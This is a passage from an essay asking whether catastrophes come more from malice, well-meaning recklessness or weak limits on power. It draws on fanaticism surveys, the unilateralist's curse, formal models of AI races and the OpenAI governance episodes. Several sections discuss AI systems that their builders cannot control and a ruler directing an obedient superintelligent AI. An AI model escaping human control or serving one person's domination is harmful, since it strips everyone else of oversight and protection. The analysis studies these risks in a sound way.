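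This is a reasonable way to study why people commit mass murder. But a list that leaves out unintended deaths can't show that cruel or hateful aims are more dangerous than carelessness. At most it shows that when rulers kill on purpose, fanaticism is usually involved.

The authors defend the rule by arguing that intentional killings reveal a killer's terminal preferences, the things he wants for their own sake, and that these predict future harm better than his accidents do. They compare this to the law, which treats murder as worse than manslaughter partly because a murderer is more likely to do harm again. They complete the defence with the argument from growing control, that accidents should become rarer as technology matures while a murderer's preferences will remain.

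I would accept this for a sadist, but many intentional killings are a means to something else. By the paper's own account, Stalin worsened the Ukrainian famine to destroy independence movements. That suggests he valued control of Ukraine far more than Ukrainian lives, which is alarming enough as a guide to his future conduct, but it doesn't show that he wanted the deaths for their own sake. Reckless acts reveal preferences too. A ruler who repeatedly gambles with his subjects' lives has shown how little he values them, much like Justice Kavanaugh's repeat offender.

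Some readers of the essay also doubted how much ideology explained the killing. One argued that wars of conquest are a constant of history and that ideology often merely accompanies them. He said the Mongols didn't think their enemies were evil and just wanted an empire. One author replied that no single cause explains such events, but that the Holocaust, Stalin's Great Purge and the Cultural Revolution plausibly would not have happened without fanaticism. The reply is convincing for those three cases, but it is less clear that the wars depended on fanaticism, since Germany and Japan might have fought over territory under other leaders with other beliefs.

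### Would a barely benevolent ruler be enough?

If outcomes come to depend on the ruler's values, the view gives a surprising reason for optimism. Suppose somebody controlled an AI that was intent-aligned, meaning that it tries to do what the person directing it wants, and powerful enough to end poverty and cure most diseases. Helping everyone would then require very little sacrifice from that person, who could tell the AI to improve people's lives and choose one of its proposals.

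No ruler has ever been in that position. Even the most powerful worried about rivals, illness and death, and could rarely help their subjects without giving something up. Someone free of these constraints might produce a very good future as long as he preferred, even slightly, that other people do well. People whose cruelty outweighs their sympathy seem to be rare, so the odds of a good future might be good even if callous people are unusually common among the powerful.

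This argument supports a lower standard of character, and its strength depends a good deal on how rare the dangerous exceptions are. The fanaticism essay reports some uncomfortable evidence about that from a survey of 3,082 adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The results cover the 1,084 who passed attention checks and met other conditions. Respondents were asked whether, if hell didn't exist, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever".

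The authors were most interested in people who agreed with that statement, chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and thought that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved this. Between 11 and 14 per cent of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan gave all three answers, as did between 19 and 25 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Support for creating hell correlated modestly with sadism (0.25, where 1 is a perfect correlation) and with several attitudes the authors associate with fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37).

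The authors list many good reasons to distrust these figures. The samples came from online panels and didn't represent the countries' populations. People who are paid per survey often click through quickly, and some may have read the question as asking only whether they disapproved of evil. Many answers were inconsistent. In Pakistan, only 13 per cent of respondents met the conditions for inclusion. Of those, 51 per cent agreed that we should create hell, but only about 10 per cent gave all three answers.

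Almost nobody who wants hell to exist would build one by hand, but the authors worry that a sufficiently powerful AI could make carrying out a wish as easy as answering a survey. Even if only a tenth of the American and British respondents who gave all three answers meant them, about one person in a hundred would be a disastrous choice of ruler. The chance of a good outcome would then be about 99%, but only if rulers resemble the respondents and nothing else can go wrong.

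A slight preference for other people's welfare may also extend only to some people. A ruler could feel kindly towards most of his subjects and still order his AI to "cure" gay people or religious dissenters, sincerely believing he was helping them. The AI would make that as easy as ending poverty. Letting voters decide wouldn't remove the problem, since majorities have often wanted to do similar things to unpopular minorities.

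An idealist might even be worse than an egoist, because a mildly kind egoist might leave other people alone where a devoted reformer would not. The fanaticism essay suggests that most selfish people would be happy with a galaxy or two, which would leave plenty for everybody else. Moral ambitions are harder to satisfy, since someone who thinks that every unbeliever anywhere is an offence against God has a reason to care about even the most distant galaxy.

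Optimists sometimes hope that the AI would correct such mistakes by working out what the ruler would want if he knew more and had thought for longer, instead of obeying his present wishes. In the essay's example, the leader of a theocratic state gains control of a superintelligent AI in 2040. He has overseen thousands of executions in the name of his faith. If he learned that his beliefs were false, he would have to see his life's work as a series of pointless atrocities, so an AI that served his deepest preferences might conclude that he would rather never find out. He may also want to become more devout rather than more open-minded, so the kind of reflection he values might only harden his views.

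Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed an early version of this approach, thought that a terrorist group capable of building such an AI would probably have learned enough humility to use it well. But the essay argues that the group could steal the technology or adapt someone else's, and notes that fanatical regimes have built rockets and nuclear weapons without becoming any wiser.

### Fanatics who mean well

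Many fanatics would pass a test of altruistic intent. Communist revolutionaries often wanted equality and prosperity for ordinary people, and some killed for those aims with a clear conscience. The essay quotes Bentham's remark that fanaticism "has pressed conscience into service". Malevolent people are generally self-centred, but fanatics are often willing to die for their cause, which is hard to explain as selfishness.

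The essay suggests that sincere believers may in some cases be more dangerous than cynics, because a cynic will often take a bribe or accept a compromise, while a fanatic regards both as betrayal. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who believes that meaning well is a good sign.

The authors say that fanatics lack humility, moderation, concern for people who disagree with them, and moral limits on what they will do to win, but they don't conclude that strong moral convictions are bad. Martin Luther King held views that were radical for his time, and nobody would call him less sincere than Lenin, but he stayed open to evidence, built coalitions across racial lines and opposed violence. The authors would therefore still say that a ruler's values matter most, and would count how he treats opponents and whether he can admit a mistake among those values.

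They give the same reply to the idea that concentrated power is the real problem. One of them argued, in answer to a reader, that the United States had an extreme advantage in power between about 1990 and 2015, yet there was less war between states than in most other periods. The author thinks that who holds the power matters most, and that the same advantage in the hands of fanatics leads to genocide.

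This version of the view is much more plausible than trust in sincerity, but it requires forecasters to know more than whether a leader truly wants to help people. They also need to know which people he wants to help, what he would do to those in the way, and what would persuade him that he was wrong.

The view also risks becoming true by definition. In 1965 and 1966, the Indonesian army and its allies killed between 500,000 and a million people in a purge of communists, with American encouragement and support. The American government saw itself as defending freedom. A supporter of the view can reply that this anti-communism was itself fanatical, since it divided the world into good and evil and excused almost any method, and that it betrayed the liberal values it claimed to protect. That may well be fair, but if we judge a government's values to be bad only after the killings, that judgment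 can't have helped us predict them. To be useful, the view has to help us identify dangerous convictions beforehand, including in people whose stated principles we share.

Carla would pass even a demanding test of good intent. She hates nobody, she would never use violence, and she wants to feed people whatever their religion or politics. According to the essay, there is no motivation for mass harm without hatred. But Carla could cause mass harm without any motivation to do so, because the crops will fail if her microbe spreads in the wrong way, whatever she wanted.

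## The view that well-meaning recklessness is the main danger

Some people would say that most of the danger comes from well-meaning people who make mistakes or gamble, so Carla is the typical danger and the sadist is the exception. On this view, hardly anyone who could do vast harm wants to, but anyone can misjudge a risk, or judge it correctly and take it anyway.

Part of the case is arithmetic. Suppose that one powerful person in a hundred is cruel enough to cause a catastrophe on purpose, and always succeeds. The other ninety-nine would together cause about as many catastrophes if each ran a 1 per cent risk, and about five times as many if each ran Carla's 5 per cent. These figures are invented, and a proper comparison with malice needs better ones, but they show that when nearly everyone is well-meaning, a little recklessness in each person can cause as many catastrophes as malice does.

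Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, recounts that in 1942 Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, learned from J. Robert Oppenheimer that an atomic explosion might set off a fusion reaction in the oceans. Compton first thought it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. He later decided he would stop if the chance was more than about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower, so the work continued.

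Polborn calls the precision of that figure pure fantasy. The physics either allowed the reaction or didn't, and the uncertainty was whether the scientists had chosen the right model. They sometimes chose the wrong one. The designers of an early hydrogen bomb thought one isotope in its fuel was nearly inert, and the explosion was two and a half times as powerful as they had calculated. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk of three in a million comes to about 7,000 expected deaths. A risk of 1 per cent, which Polborn suggests might have been more realistic at the time, comes to 23 million.

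Not all the scientists were sure beforehand that the first nuclear test would not ignite the atmosphere. Much larger bombs have since exploded without doing so, which shows that the test was safe. None of the scientists wanted to burn the planet, and according to Albert Speer's memoirs, even Hitler disliked the idea.

### "Good guys" and machines that nobody controls

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the view further than most. In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer people who hope that "good guys" will build superintelligent AI first.

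Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current techniques don't produce AIs that do what their operators intend. Engineers would normally fix this through a lot of trial and error, but a serious mistake with a superintelligence would leave nobody to try again. They also think today's engineers understand their systems far too poorly to succeed at the first attempt. AI developers don't even have the kind of careful safety manuals that the operators at Chernobyl neglected, which were written for a well-understood reactor. They conclude that it doesn't matter who builds the AI, because it won't automatically take on its builders' preferences.

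This view depends on the premise that nobody will know how to control a superintelligence by the time somebody can build one. In the weighted average *cV* + (1 − *c*)*N*, where *c* is the share of the outcome that a ruler controls, Yudkowsky and Soares in effect put *c* at about zero, so replacing a cruel ruler with a kind one would change almost nothing. If developers could make the AI intent-aligned, *c* would be close to 1 and the builder's values would matter a great deal. People who fear a new Hitler with an obedient superhuman AI are assuming that somebody will already have solved the control problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares consider unsolved.

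The conclusion doesn't depend on *c* being exactly zero. Suppose a careful developer had a 10 per cent chance of keeping control and a careless one had 2 per cent. Who went first would matter somewhat, but the careful developer would still fail nine times in ten, so her good character would be a poor reason to hurry. Under this argument, good intentions could still help in one way, because someone who cared about other people and accepted the premise would stop building.

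### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 a wealthy grazier called Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia. Many other people could have done the same and hadn't. Austin reportedly thought that a few rabbits could do little harm and would provide some hunting. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses Austin's rabbits to illustrate a general problem. When any one of several people can carry out an idea alone, the person who thinks best of it decides for everybody. If the idea is bad, that person is likely to be the one who has misjudged it most. The same thing happens at auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who has most overestimated what the item is worth.

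The model has *N* agents, all of whom care only about the common good. None of them knows the true value of an act. Each estimates it with an independent random error and acts if her estimate is above zero. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. An agent then acts wrongly if her error is greater than 1, which happens about 16 per cent of the time. In a group of five, the chance that everyone holds back is 0.84⁵, or about 42 per cent, so the chance that at least one agent acts is about 58 per cent.

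The problem gets worse with more agents. Bostrom and his co-authors imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. If spraying had a value of −1 and the countries' errors in judging it were independent, the chance that at least one would spray would be about 97 per cent. Even at a value of −2, where a single country would spray only about one time in forty-four, the chance that at least one of the twenty would do so would be about 37 per cent.

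The agents in the model are unselfish and unbiased, each as likely to underestimate the value as to overestimate it. The average of their estimates would usually be about right, but the group acts on the highest. (The curse works in reverse when any one member can veto something good.) Real agents' errors are seldom independent, since scientists in the same field read the same papers. This makes it less likely that one agent's estimate will be far from the others', but more likely that they will all be wrong together.

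Bostrom and colleagues propose several remedies. One is for the agents to share their data and reasoning before anyone acts, although they may not know who the others are, and sometimes the information is itself the danger. Another is for each agent to require a higher estimate of the act's value before going ahead, as sensible bidders lower their bids. Under one set of assumptions about which acts are worth doing, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that the best threshold rises from 0 for a single agent to 0.54 for two and 1 for four. With four agents, raising the threshold to 1 cuts the chance of a mistake from about 50 per cent to about 9 per cent when the act is worth −1. When the act is worth +1, somebody still goes ahead about 94 per cent of the time.

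Agents who disagree about whether to act can still agree on how to decide. Even letting the tallest person choose would cut the risk for five agents from 58 per cent to 16, and a majority vote would cut it to about 3. In 1974 American microbiologists paused experiments on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, so that they could discuss the dangers together. The pause held until they agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference in February 1975. A vote is harder to arrange when one country intends to ignore the result, or when the act would affect millions of people who couldn't carry it out themselves.

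A historical objection is that much of what people now count as progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries would have stopped. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay defending such people, stresses that Bostrom and his co-authors concede much of this objection. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have suppressed dissent so strongly that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of it. The record is also less reassuring about acts like Carla's, because nobody can recall her microbe, whereas a wrong-headed pamphlet usually does limited harm.

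### Racing out of distrust

The worse a rival's victory looks, the more risk it seems worth taking to prevent it. Carla might believe that her microbe needs two more years of trials and still release it this spring, because a rival she distrusts is about to release a worse one. Similar fears helped motivate the founders of several leading AI companies.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team doesn't care which team succeeds if its enmity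 is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if its enmity is 1.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Suppose every team has chosen the same *s*, and one of them considers reducing its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*:

- The reduction raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*.
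- The team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more likely to fail. The expected cost is *ε*/*n*.

The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* ≥ *en*.

If *μ* is 2, five teams with maximum enmity choose a safety level of 0.4 and face a 60 per cent chance of disaster. Halving the enmity reduces that chance to 20 per cent. Two teams take no risk, even with maximum enmity, if neither knows its own capability or the other's. But if both capabilities are public, the team in front chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, so a team that is only just ahead takes almost no precautions. The risk for the two teams then rises from zero to about 42 per cent.

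In this model, a person can have high enmity without hating her rivals. A kind person who believes her rivals would set up a permanent tyranny could easily have an *e* close to 1. Someone who mainly wants to be rich might have a lower *e*, because he would still benefit from the medicines that a rival's AI discovered.

In Polborn's model, everyone dies if the least restrained version of a technology crosses an unknown threshold. A player who is more careful than the most reckless rival therefore gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer, so in equilibrium all players choose the same level of restraint. The player who values victory most, relative to survival, determines that level. That player could be a greedy company, or one that sincerely thinks humanity's future depends on its winning.

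These models differ on whether more rivals increase the danger. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, extra teams usually do. Polborn found that when the prize is small compared with the loss, the danger is greatest with two rivals, because a little extra recklessness is less likely to decide who wins a crowded race.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at a wide range of mental tasks. They assume that being first is extremely valuable and that unsafe development could be catastrophic. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. If the industry's total resources are fixed, spreading them over more firms increases the share that goes to speed and makes a catastrophe more likely when a firm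 reaches AGI.

The three researchers also find that a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI only if the number of firms in the market is below a critical size. Above that size, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that a firm that stayed out would suffer the catastrophe too, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it makes the result safer in a market below the critical size and more dangerous in one above it.

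None of these firms has to be idealistic, so the paper doesn't show that good intentions cause races. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, shows how they could make one worse. Let *V* be the value of a safe AGI, *I* the cost of deploying it and *D* the cost of a catastrophe. A developer thinks her own system would be safe with probability *π*₁ and her rival's with probability *π*₂. She also expects the rival to go ahead if she doesn't, and to take the whole prize if his system works. Going first is then better than waiting by

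*π*₁*V* − *I* + *D*(*π*₁ − *π*₂).

If the two probabilities are equal, *D* cancels out, because she would suffer the catastrophe whoever caused it. If she thinks she is the safer developer, a larger catastrophe gives her a stronger reason to go first. Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". Suppose *I* is 50, *D* is 500, and she puts her own chance of success at 60 per cent and her rival's at 50. The premium is then 50, which covers the cost of deployment, so she would go first even for a very small prize. Her rival may believe just as sincerely that he is safer, but they can't both be right.

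Tan's developer assumes that her rival won't stop. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, disputes this. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by building, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. But suppose the winner's AI has a chance *q* of causing doom, and let *W* be the gain from winning and *D* the loss from doom. If the other side pauses, building alone is worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD* and pausing is worth zero, so pausing is better when *q* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*). If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, each side would rather pause at any risk above 10 per cent, provided it is sure the other will too.

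That makes an agreement possible, though each side still needs a way to check on the other. It also makes grand ambitions a problem. One reader of the essay pointed out that someone who expects victory to let her shape the whole future by her own values might think winning is as good as doom is bad, which would put her cutoff at 50 per cent. *Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and a co-author, argues that even the selfish case for racing underestimates the risks, exaggerates the private benefits and neglects the alternatives.

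### Counting the benefits to billions

Even without a rival, someone who cares about billions of people may accept a risk that a selfish person would refuse. Imagine a project that will kill everybody with probability *p* and otherwise succeed. Its developer would gain *g* from success and lose *l* by dying. If she is selfish, she goes ahead when

(1 − *p*)*g* > *pl*, which means *p* < *g*/(*g* + *l*).

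If she is an altruist, she also counts *N* other people, who would each gain *b* from success and lose *h* by dying, on average. She goes ahead when

(1 − *p*)(*g* + *Nb*) > *p*(*l* + *Nh*).

When *N* is in the billions, her own stake hardly matters, and the condition is very close to *p* < *b*/(*b* + *h*). She therefore accepts more risk than a selfish person in her position whenever *b*/*h* is greater than *g*/*l*.

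A healthy millionaire might well be in that position. Suppose the rest of her life is worth 100 units to her, and success would add only 5 because she already has most of what she wants. If she is selfish, she refuses any risk above about 5 per cent. Other people also have 100 units each to lose, but ending poverty and disease would give each of them another 50. If she is altruistic, she accepts any risk below one in three. At a risk of 20 per cent, the developer would stop if she were selfish but carry on if she were altruistic, even though the expected number of deaths, with 8 billion people alive, is 1.6 billion.

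Self-interest can strongly discourage people from taking risks. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that people would pay about $100,000 each to avoid a 1 per cent risk of death. He finds that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even if future generations count for nothing. The altruist values her own life as much as anyone does, but she lets other people's gains outweigh it. For the same reason, the threat of bankruptcy or prison might stop Carla if she were selfish, but not as she is.

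Caring about more people doesn't always make someone bolder. If everybody stood to gain and lose in the same proportion as the developer, *N* would cancel out, and the altruist and the egoist would have the same limit. A selfish old man with ten years left might accept an enormous risk for a chance of living for centuries, while an altruist in his place would think of the children with most of their lives ahead of them. Someone who also counts people not yet born sees far more to lose from extinction, and might refuse almost any risk, as Compton did at first. Such a person could still talk herself into a gamble if she thought waiting endangered those people too.

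### Whether a careful altruist would hold back

One objection is that a careful altruist would foresee all this. She would lower her estimate of her own project because others had decided against similar ones, and she would ask why her rivals were equally sure of being the safe ones. The post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that people are wrong to think the unilateralist's curse afflicts any group of agents, however rational.

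The objection is right that altruism alone doesn't make anyone reckless. It does so when combined with overconfidence, and a careful altruist has a reason to hold back that a malicious person lacks. But she has to realise that she is in such a situation and have some idea how many others are in it. Her caution also doesn't stop the others from acting. If four of five agents raise their threshold for acting to 1 and the fifth doesn't, the chance that someone takes the act worth −1 falls from 58 per cent to about 23, and most of the remaining risk comes from the fifth.

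In a race, holding back alone may achieve even less, and she may conclude that she can do more good by staying in. But in a model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, a firm that convincingly commits itself to caution leads its rivals to slow down as well. The rivals have to believe the commitment, so a private resolution to be careful wouldn't have that effect.

Joseph Rotblat, a very careful Polish physicist, noticed in 1939 that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it used up, and realised that a chain reaction could produce an explosion of unprecedented power. He thought this was a threat to humanity and vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he began to fear that the Germans were working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. According to Bostrom and his co-authors, this started the British atomic project. Rotblat later joined the Manhattan Project. He left when he decided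 that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively, but the others finished the bomb without him.

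## The view that limits on power matter more than the holder's intent

Rotblat's scruples limited only his own actions. A long tradition in political thought holds that a society shouldn't rely on the character of powerful people, and should arrange its institutions so that a bad or foolish person in charge can't do much damage. On this view, Carla's hopes and her appetite for risk matter less than her ability to release the microbe without anyone else's consent.

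Lemieux (2018) defends a strong version of this view, in which the state's powers are so limited that even the worst people would do little damage in office. He adds that Hitler would have done little evil as head of the United States Steel Corporation. That seems right, but only because a steel company had no means of doing great evil and was subject to a government. The example is much less reassuring about a company whose product could ruin a continent's harvest.

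### Planning for knaves

In *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), Hume endorsed a maxim of earlier political writers that anyone designing a constitution should assume every man is a knave who cares only about his private interest. Otherwise, he argued, people have no protection except "the good-will of our rulers", which he considered no protection at all. He found it strange that the maxim could be true in politics when it was false as a description of people.

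He explained the puzzle by the way people behave in groups. Concern for his honour restrains a man acting alone, but a party member can count on his own side's approval for whatever helps the party, and he soon learns to despise what its opponents say. An assembly also decides by majority, so if self-interest moves most of its members, the whole body acts as if none were honest.

The point about approval applies to idealists too. If Carla's colleagues all share her hope of feeding millions, they will admire her for going ahead and dismiss the critics as timid, so they may be a poor check on her even if everyone involved is sincere. Hume advised looking at the separate interest of each body that holds power and asking whether the division of power makes that interest match the public's. Alexander Hamilton later borrowed the knave maxim from Hume.

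Madison, in *The Federalist No. 51* (1788), applied similar reasoning to the proposed American constitution. Written boundaries between the branches of government aren't enough to keep officials within their powers, so Madison wanted to give the officials in each branch the legal means and a personal motive to resist the others. A president who vetoes a bill that would weaken the presidency is also protecting his own position. Madison wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition" and that people would need no government if they were angels. He regarded elections as the main control and described the internal checks as additional precautions.

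A senator can block a zealous president without knowing whether the president means well, which is a great advantage if sincerity is hard to judge. But such checks work only if the people who limit a leader's power have different aims from the leader. If they would all gain from the same gamble, their ambitions will reinforce each other.

Adam Smith relied on competition between traders. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) he wrote that he had never known much good done by people who "affected to trade for the public good". A merchant who seeks the best return usually puts his capital where it produces the most value, and so benefits society without intending to. The merchant also knows his own business better than any statesman could. Smith thought the power to direct everybody's capital would be most dangerous in the hands of someone foolish enough to believe himself fit for it.

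This argument is about knowledge as much as motive, since even a sincere director would lack the information that thousands of traders have. Smith wrote about this kind of person again in the last edition of *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1790), describing a "man of system" who falls in love with his ideal plan of government and arranges people like chess pieces, forgetting that each person moves independently.

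But profit works as a guide only if the people who would be harmed can refuse. Ben, who wants the sales, is the kind of ordinary trader Smith preferred, and he ruins a province whose smallholders never bought anything from him.

### Removing rulers, and distrusting zeal

Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher, thought political theorists since Plato had been wrong to focus on who should rule, which they had answered with "the best", "the people" or "the workers". He asked instead how to set up a state so that people can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed. Popper (1988) summarised this argument, from his wartime book *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, in *From the archives*, an article for The Economist.

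Stabroek News' column *How can we minimise misrule?* (2016) explains one of Popper's reasons for replacing the old question of where ultimate power should lie. Anyone who asks it has already assumed that ultimate power must lie somewhere, and has therefore stopped considering how to control the rulers. His other reason was that every answer sometimes goes wrong, since even the best rulers make mistakes and majorities have voted for tyrants. He claimed that letting voters dismiss a government is the best procedure anyone has found, not that voters are usually right. He also objected to benevolent dictators because they take away everybody else's responsibility.

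Popper's remedy comes after the mistake. He called election day a day of judgement, when people who have lived through a party's period in power decide whether to keep it. That works for a tax policy, which can be reversed, but it would be little use against Carla's microbe, which would still be in the fields after voters or shareholders had dismissed everyone responsible. If an act cannot be reversed, someone must be able to refuse it beforehand.

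Justice Louis Brandeis argued that people should be most on their guard when a government's purposes are good. He was dissenting in the case described in the National Constitution Center's *Olmstead v. United States* (1928). During Prohibition, federal agents who suspected Roy Olmstead of running an illegal liquor business tapped his telephone lines without a warrant, and the US Supreme Court upheld the convictions by five votes to four. In the passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day…* (2013), Brandeis wrote that people used to freedom are naturally alert to evil-minded rulers, and that the greatest dangers come from "men of zeal, well meaning but without understanding".

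He argues that people resist malicious encroachments on their liberty more readily than well-meant ones. Many Americans would have resisted officials who tapped telephones to persecute someone, but a majority of the court accepted wiretapping to enforce the liquor laws. The argument doesn't show how common evil-minded rulers are, or how much harm they do when people fail to stop them. It also assumes that free people recognise such rulers, but Popper's example of voters choosing a dictator suggests that they sometimes don't. The court took 39 years to correct this encroachment, abandoning the *Olmstead* rule in 1967.

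### Who keeps the limits in place

But someone has to build and maintain these institutions, and a knave has little reason to do either. Hume came close to conceding this. He pointed out that the House of Commons of his day already had enough power to take over the rest of the government, because it controlled the money and could attach conditions to every grant. It held back because most of its members would have lost by doing so. The crown had many offices to give away, and with the help of "the honest and disinterested part of the house" it could usually win the votes that mattered. By Hume's own account, then, the British constitution depended on some honest members as well as on patronage.

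His defenders can reply that a constitution may need only enough honest people to tip a close vote, whereas relying on good will requires every future ruler to be good. Madison likewise accepted that limits depend on some virtue, writing in *The Federalist No. 55* that republican government presupposes more of it than any other form.

Treating people as knaves may also make them behave more like knaves. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a study of ten day-care centres in Haifa, six of which introduced a fine for parents who collected their children late. Parents at those six centres then came late more often, and continued to do so after the fine was dropped. They had apparently begun to see lateness as a service they could buy. A rule can therefore weaken the sense of obligation it replaces, though this finding doesn't justify relying on conscience alone to control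 a dangerous microbe.

### What limits cost when the ruler is good

Limits also hinder good rulers. Hume noticed that no fixed amount of royal power is right for every king, because power that is "too great in one hand, may become too little in another".

Whether a check is worth having depends on how well it distinguishes good plans from bad ones. Let *h* be the share of a leader's plans that would do harm, *L* the average loss from those plans, and *G* the average gain from the others. Suppose a check stops a fraction *b* of the harmful plans and costs the good ones a fraction *a* of their value. It does more good than harm when

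*hbL* > (1 − *h*)*aG*.

Carla's microbe has a one in twenty chance of failing, so *h* is 0.05. A ban stops everything, so *a* and *b* are both 1. It is worthwhile only if the loss from a crop failure is more than 19 times the gain from a good harvest. Suppose instead that two years of field trials would catch 80 per cent of bad microbes and reduce the value of good ones by a tenth. The trials are worthwhile if the loss is more than about 2.4 times the gain. The objection is therefore strong against bans but much weaker against delays and second opinions.

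The same formula is a problem for the claim that character hardly matters. If good people have fewer harmful plans, *h* is smaller for them and the check is worth less. Limits clearly matter more than intent only when *L* is enormous, or when nobody can tell in advance whose *h* is small.

The remaining objection is that a sufficiently powerful actor can remove the limits. Hume's explanation of the Commons suggests a reply: a usurper needs the cooperation of many other people, and most of them would be worse off if he succeeded. This reply fails if he no longer needs them, as with a tyrant whose obedient AI could replace his soldiers and clerks. People would then have to impose the limits before he acquired the AI. The reply also fails if the people he needs expect to gain from his success. This mattered in 2023, when OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman, then agreed to reinstate him after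 most employees, many of whom had a financial stake in the company, threatened to leave.

### The OpenAI board and its employees

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the stated aim of benefiting humanity. When it created a commercial subsidiary in 2019, it left the nonprofit's board in control. On paper this was an unusually strong limit, because the directors owed their duty to the mission rather than to investors and could dismiss the chief executive.

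On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors used their power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Within five days Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

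OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they depended on the staff to do the work and on Microsoft for money and computing power. Many employees were also expecting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. In Hume's account, members of the Commons protected the constitution because they would have lost by its overthrow. OpenAI's employees, by contrast, stood to lose if the board won, and perhaps many were also loyal to Altman.

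The episode is an imperfect test of whether limits work. The directors gave the public very little explanation, so employees may have reasonably believed that the board was wrong. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the dismissal, attributed it to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety, and concluded that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Someone who favours limits on power could even see the resistance to the dismissal as a check on an unaccountable board. Still, the right to dismiss a leader limits him much less when the staff would leave with him.

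### The restructuring and Musk's lawsuit

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a business that must consider a public purpose as well as its shareholders' returns. Under this plan, the nonprofit would have lost control. In this case the company had outside enforcers, because the attorneys general of California and Delaware have a legal duty to protect charitable assets. After discussions with both offices, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in charge.

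OpenAI completed the revised plan on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the company and kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) says that his office investigated for a year and a half and secured concessions on the proper use of charitable assets, priority for safety, and OpenAI's staying in California.

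Among these cases, this is probably the best example of a limit changing what a developer did. OpenAI accepted a different structure from the one it wanted because officials it couldn't dismiss had the power to take it to court. The result was less satisfactory by Madison's standards, because most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so largely the same people ran the company and oversaw it.

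Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it money in its early years, sued to enforce its original purpose, claiming that it had broken a charitable trust by becoming commercial. Mondaq's Chinese-language legal commentary *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* reports that on 18 May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, both on the charitable trust and on a related claim of unjust enrichment. The jurors had to decide the time limit first and stop if they found he had missed it, so they never decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted their verdict two days later.

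Musk asked for a separate final judgment so that he could appeal immediately. When Mondaq published its account, after the August filings, the judge had not granted one and Musk had not appealed. His competition claims, OpenAI's counterclaims and court-ordered mediation were continuing.

Musk also runs a rival AI developer, xAI. That isn't necessarily a flaw, since Madison expected ambitious rivals to check each other's power. But rivals sue when it suits them, and the jury found that Musk had waited too long. Many people most wanted the court to decide whether a charity for humanity's benefit may become this kind of business, and that question is still open.

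### A pledge the company could rewrite

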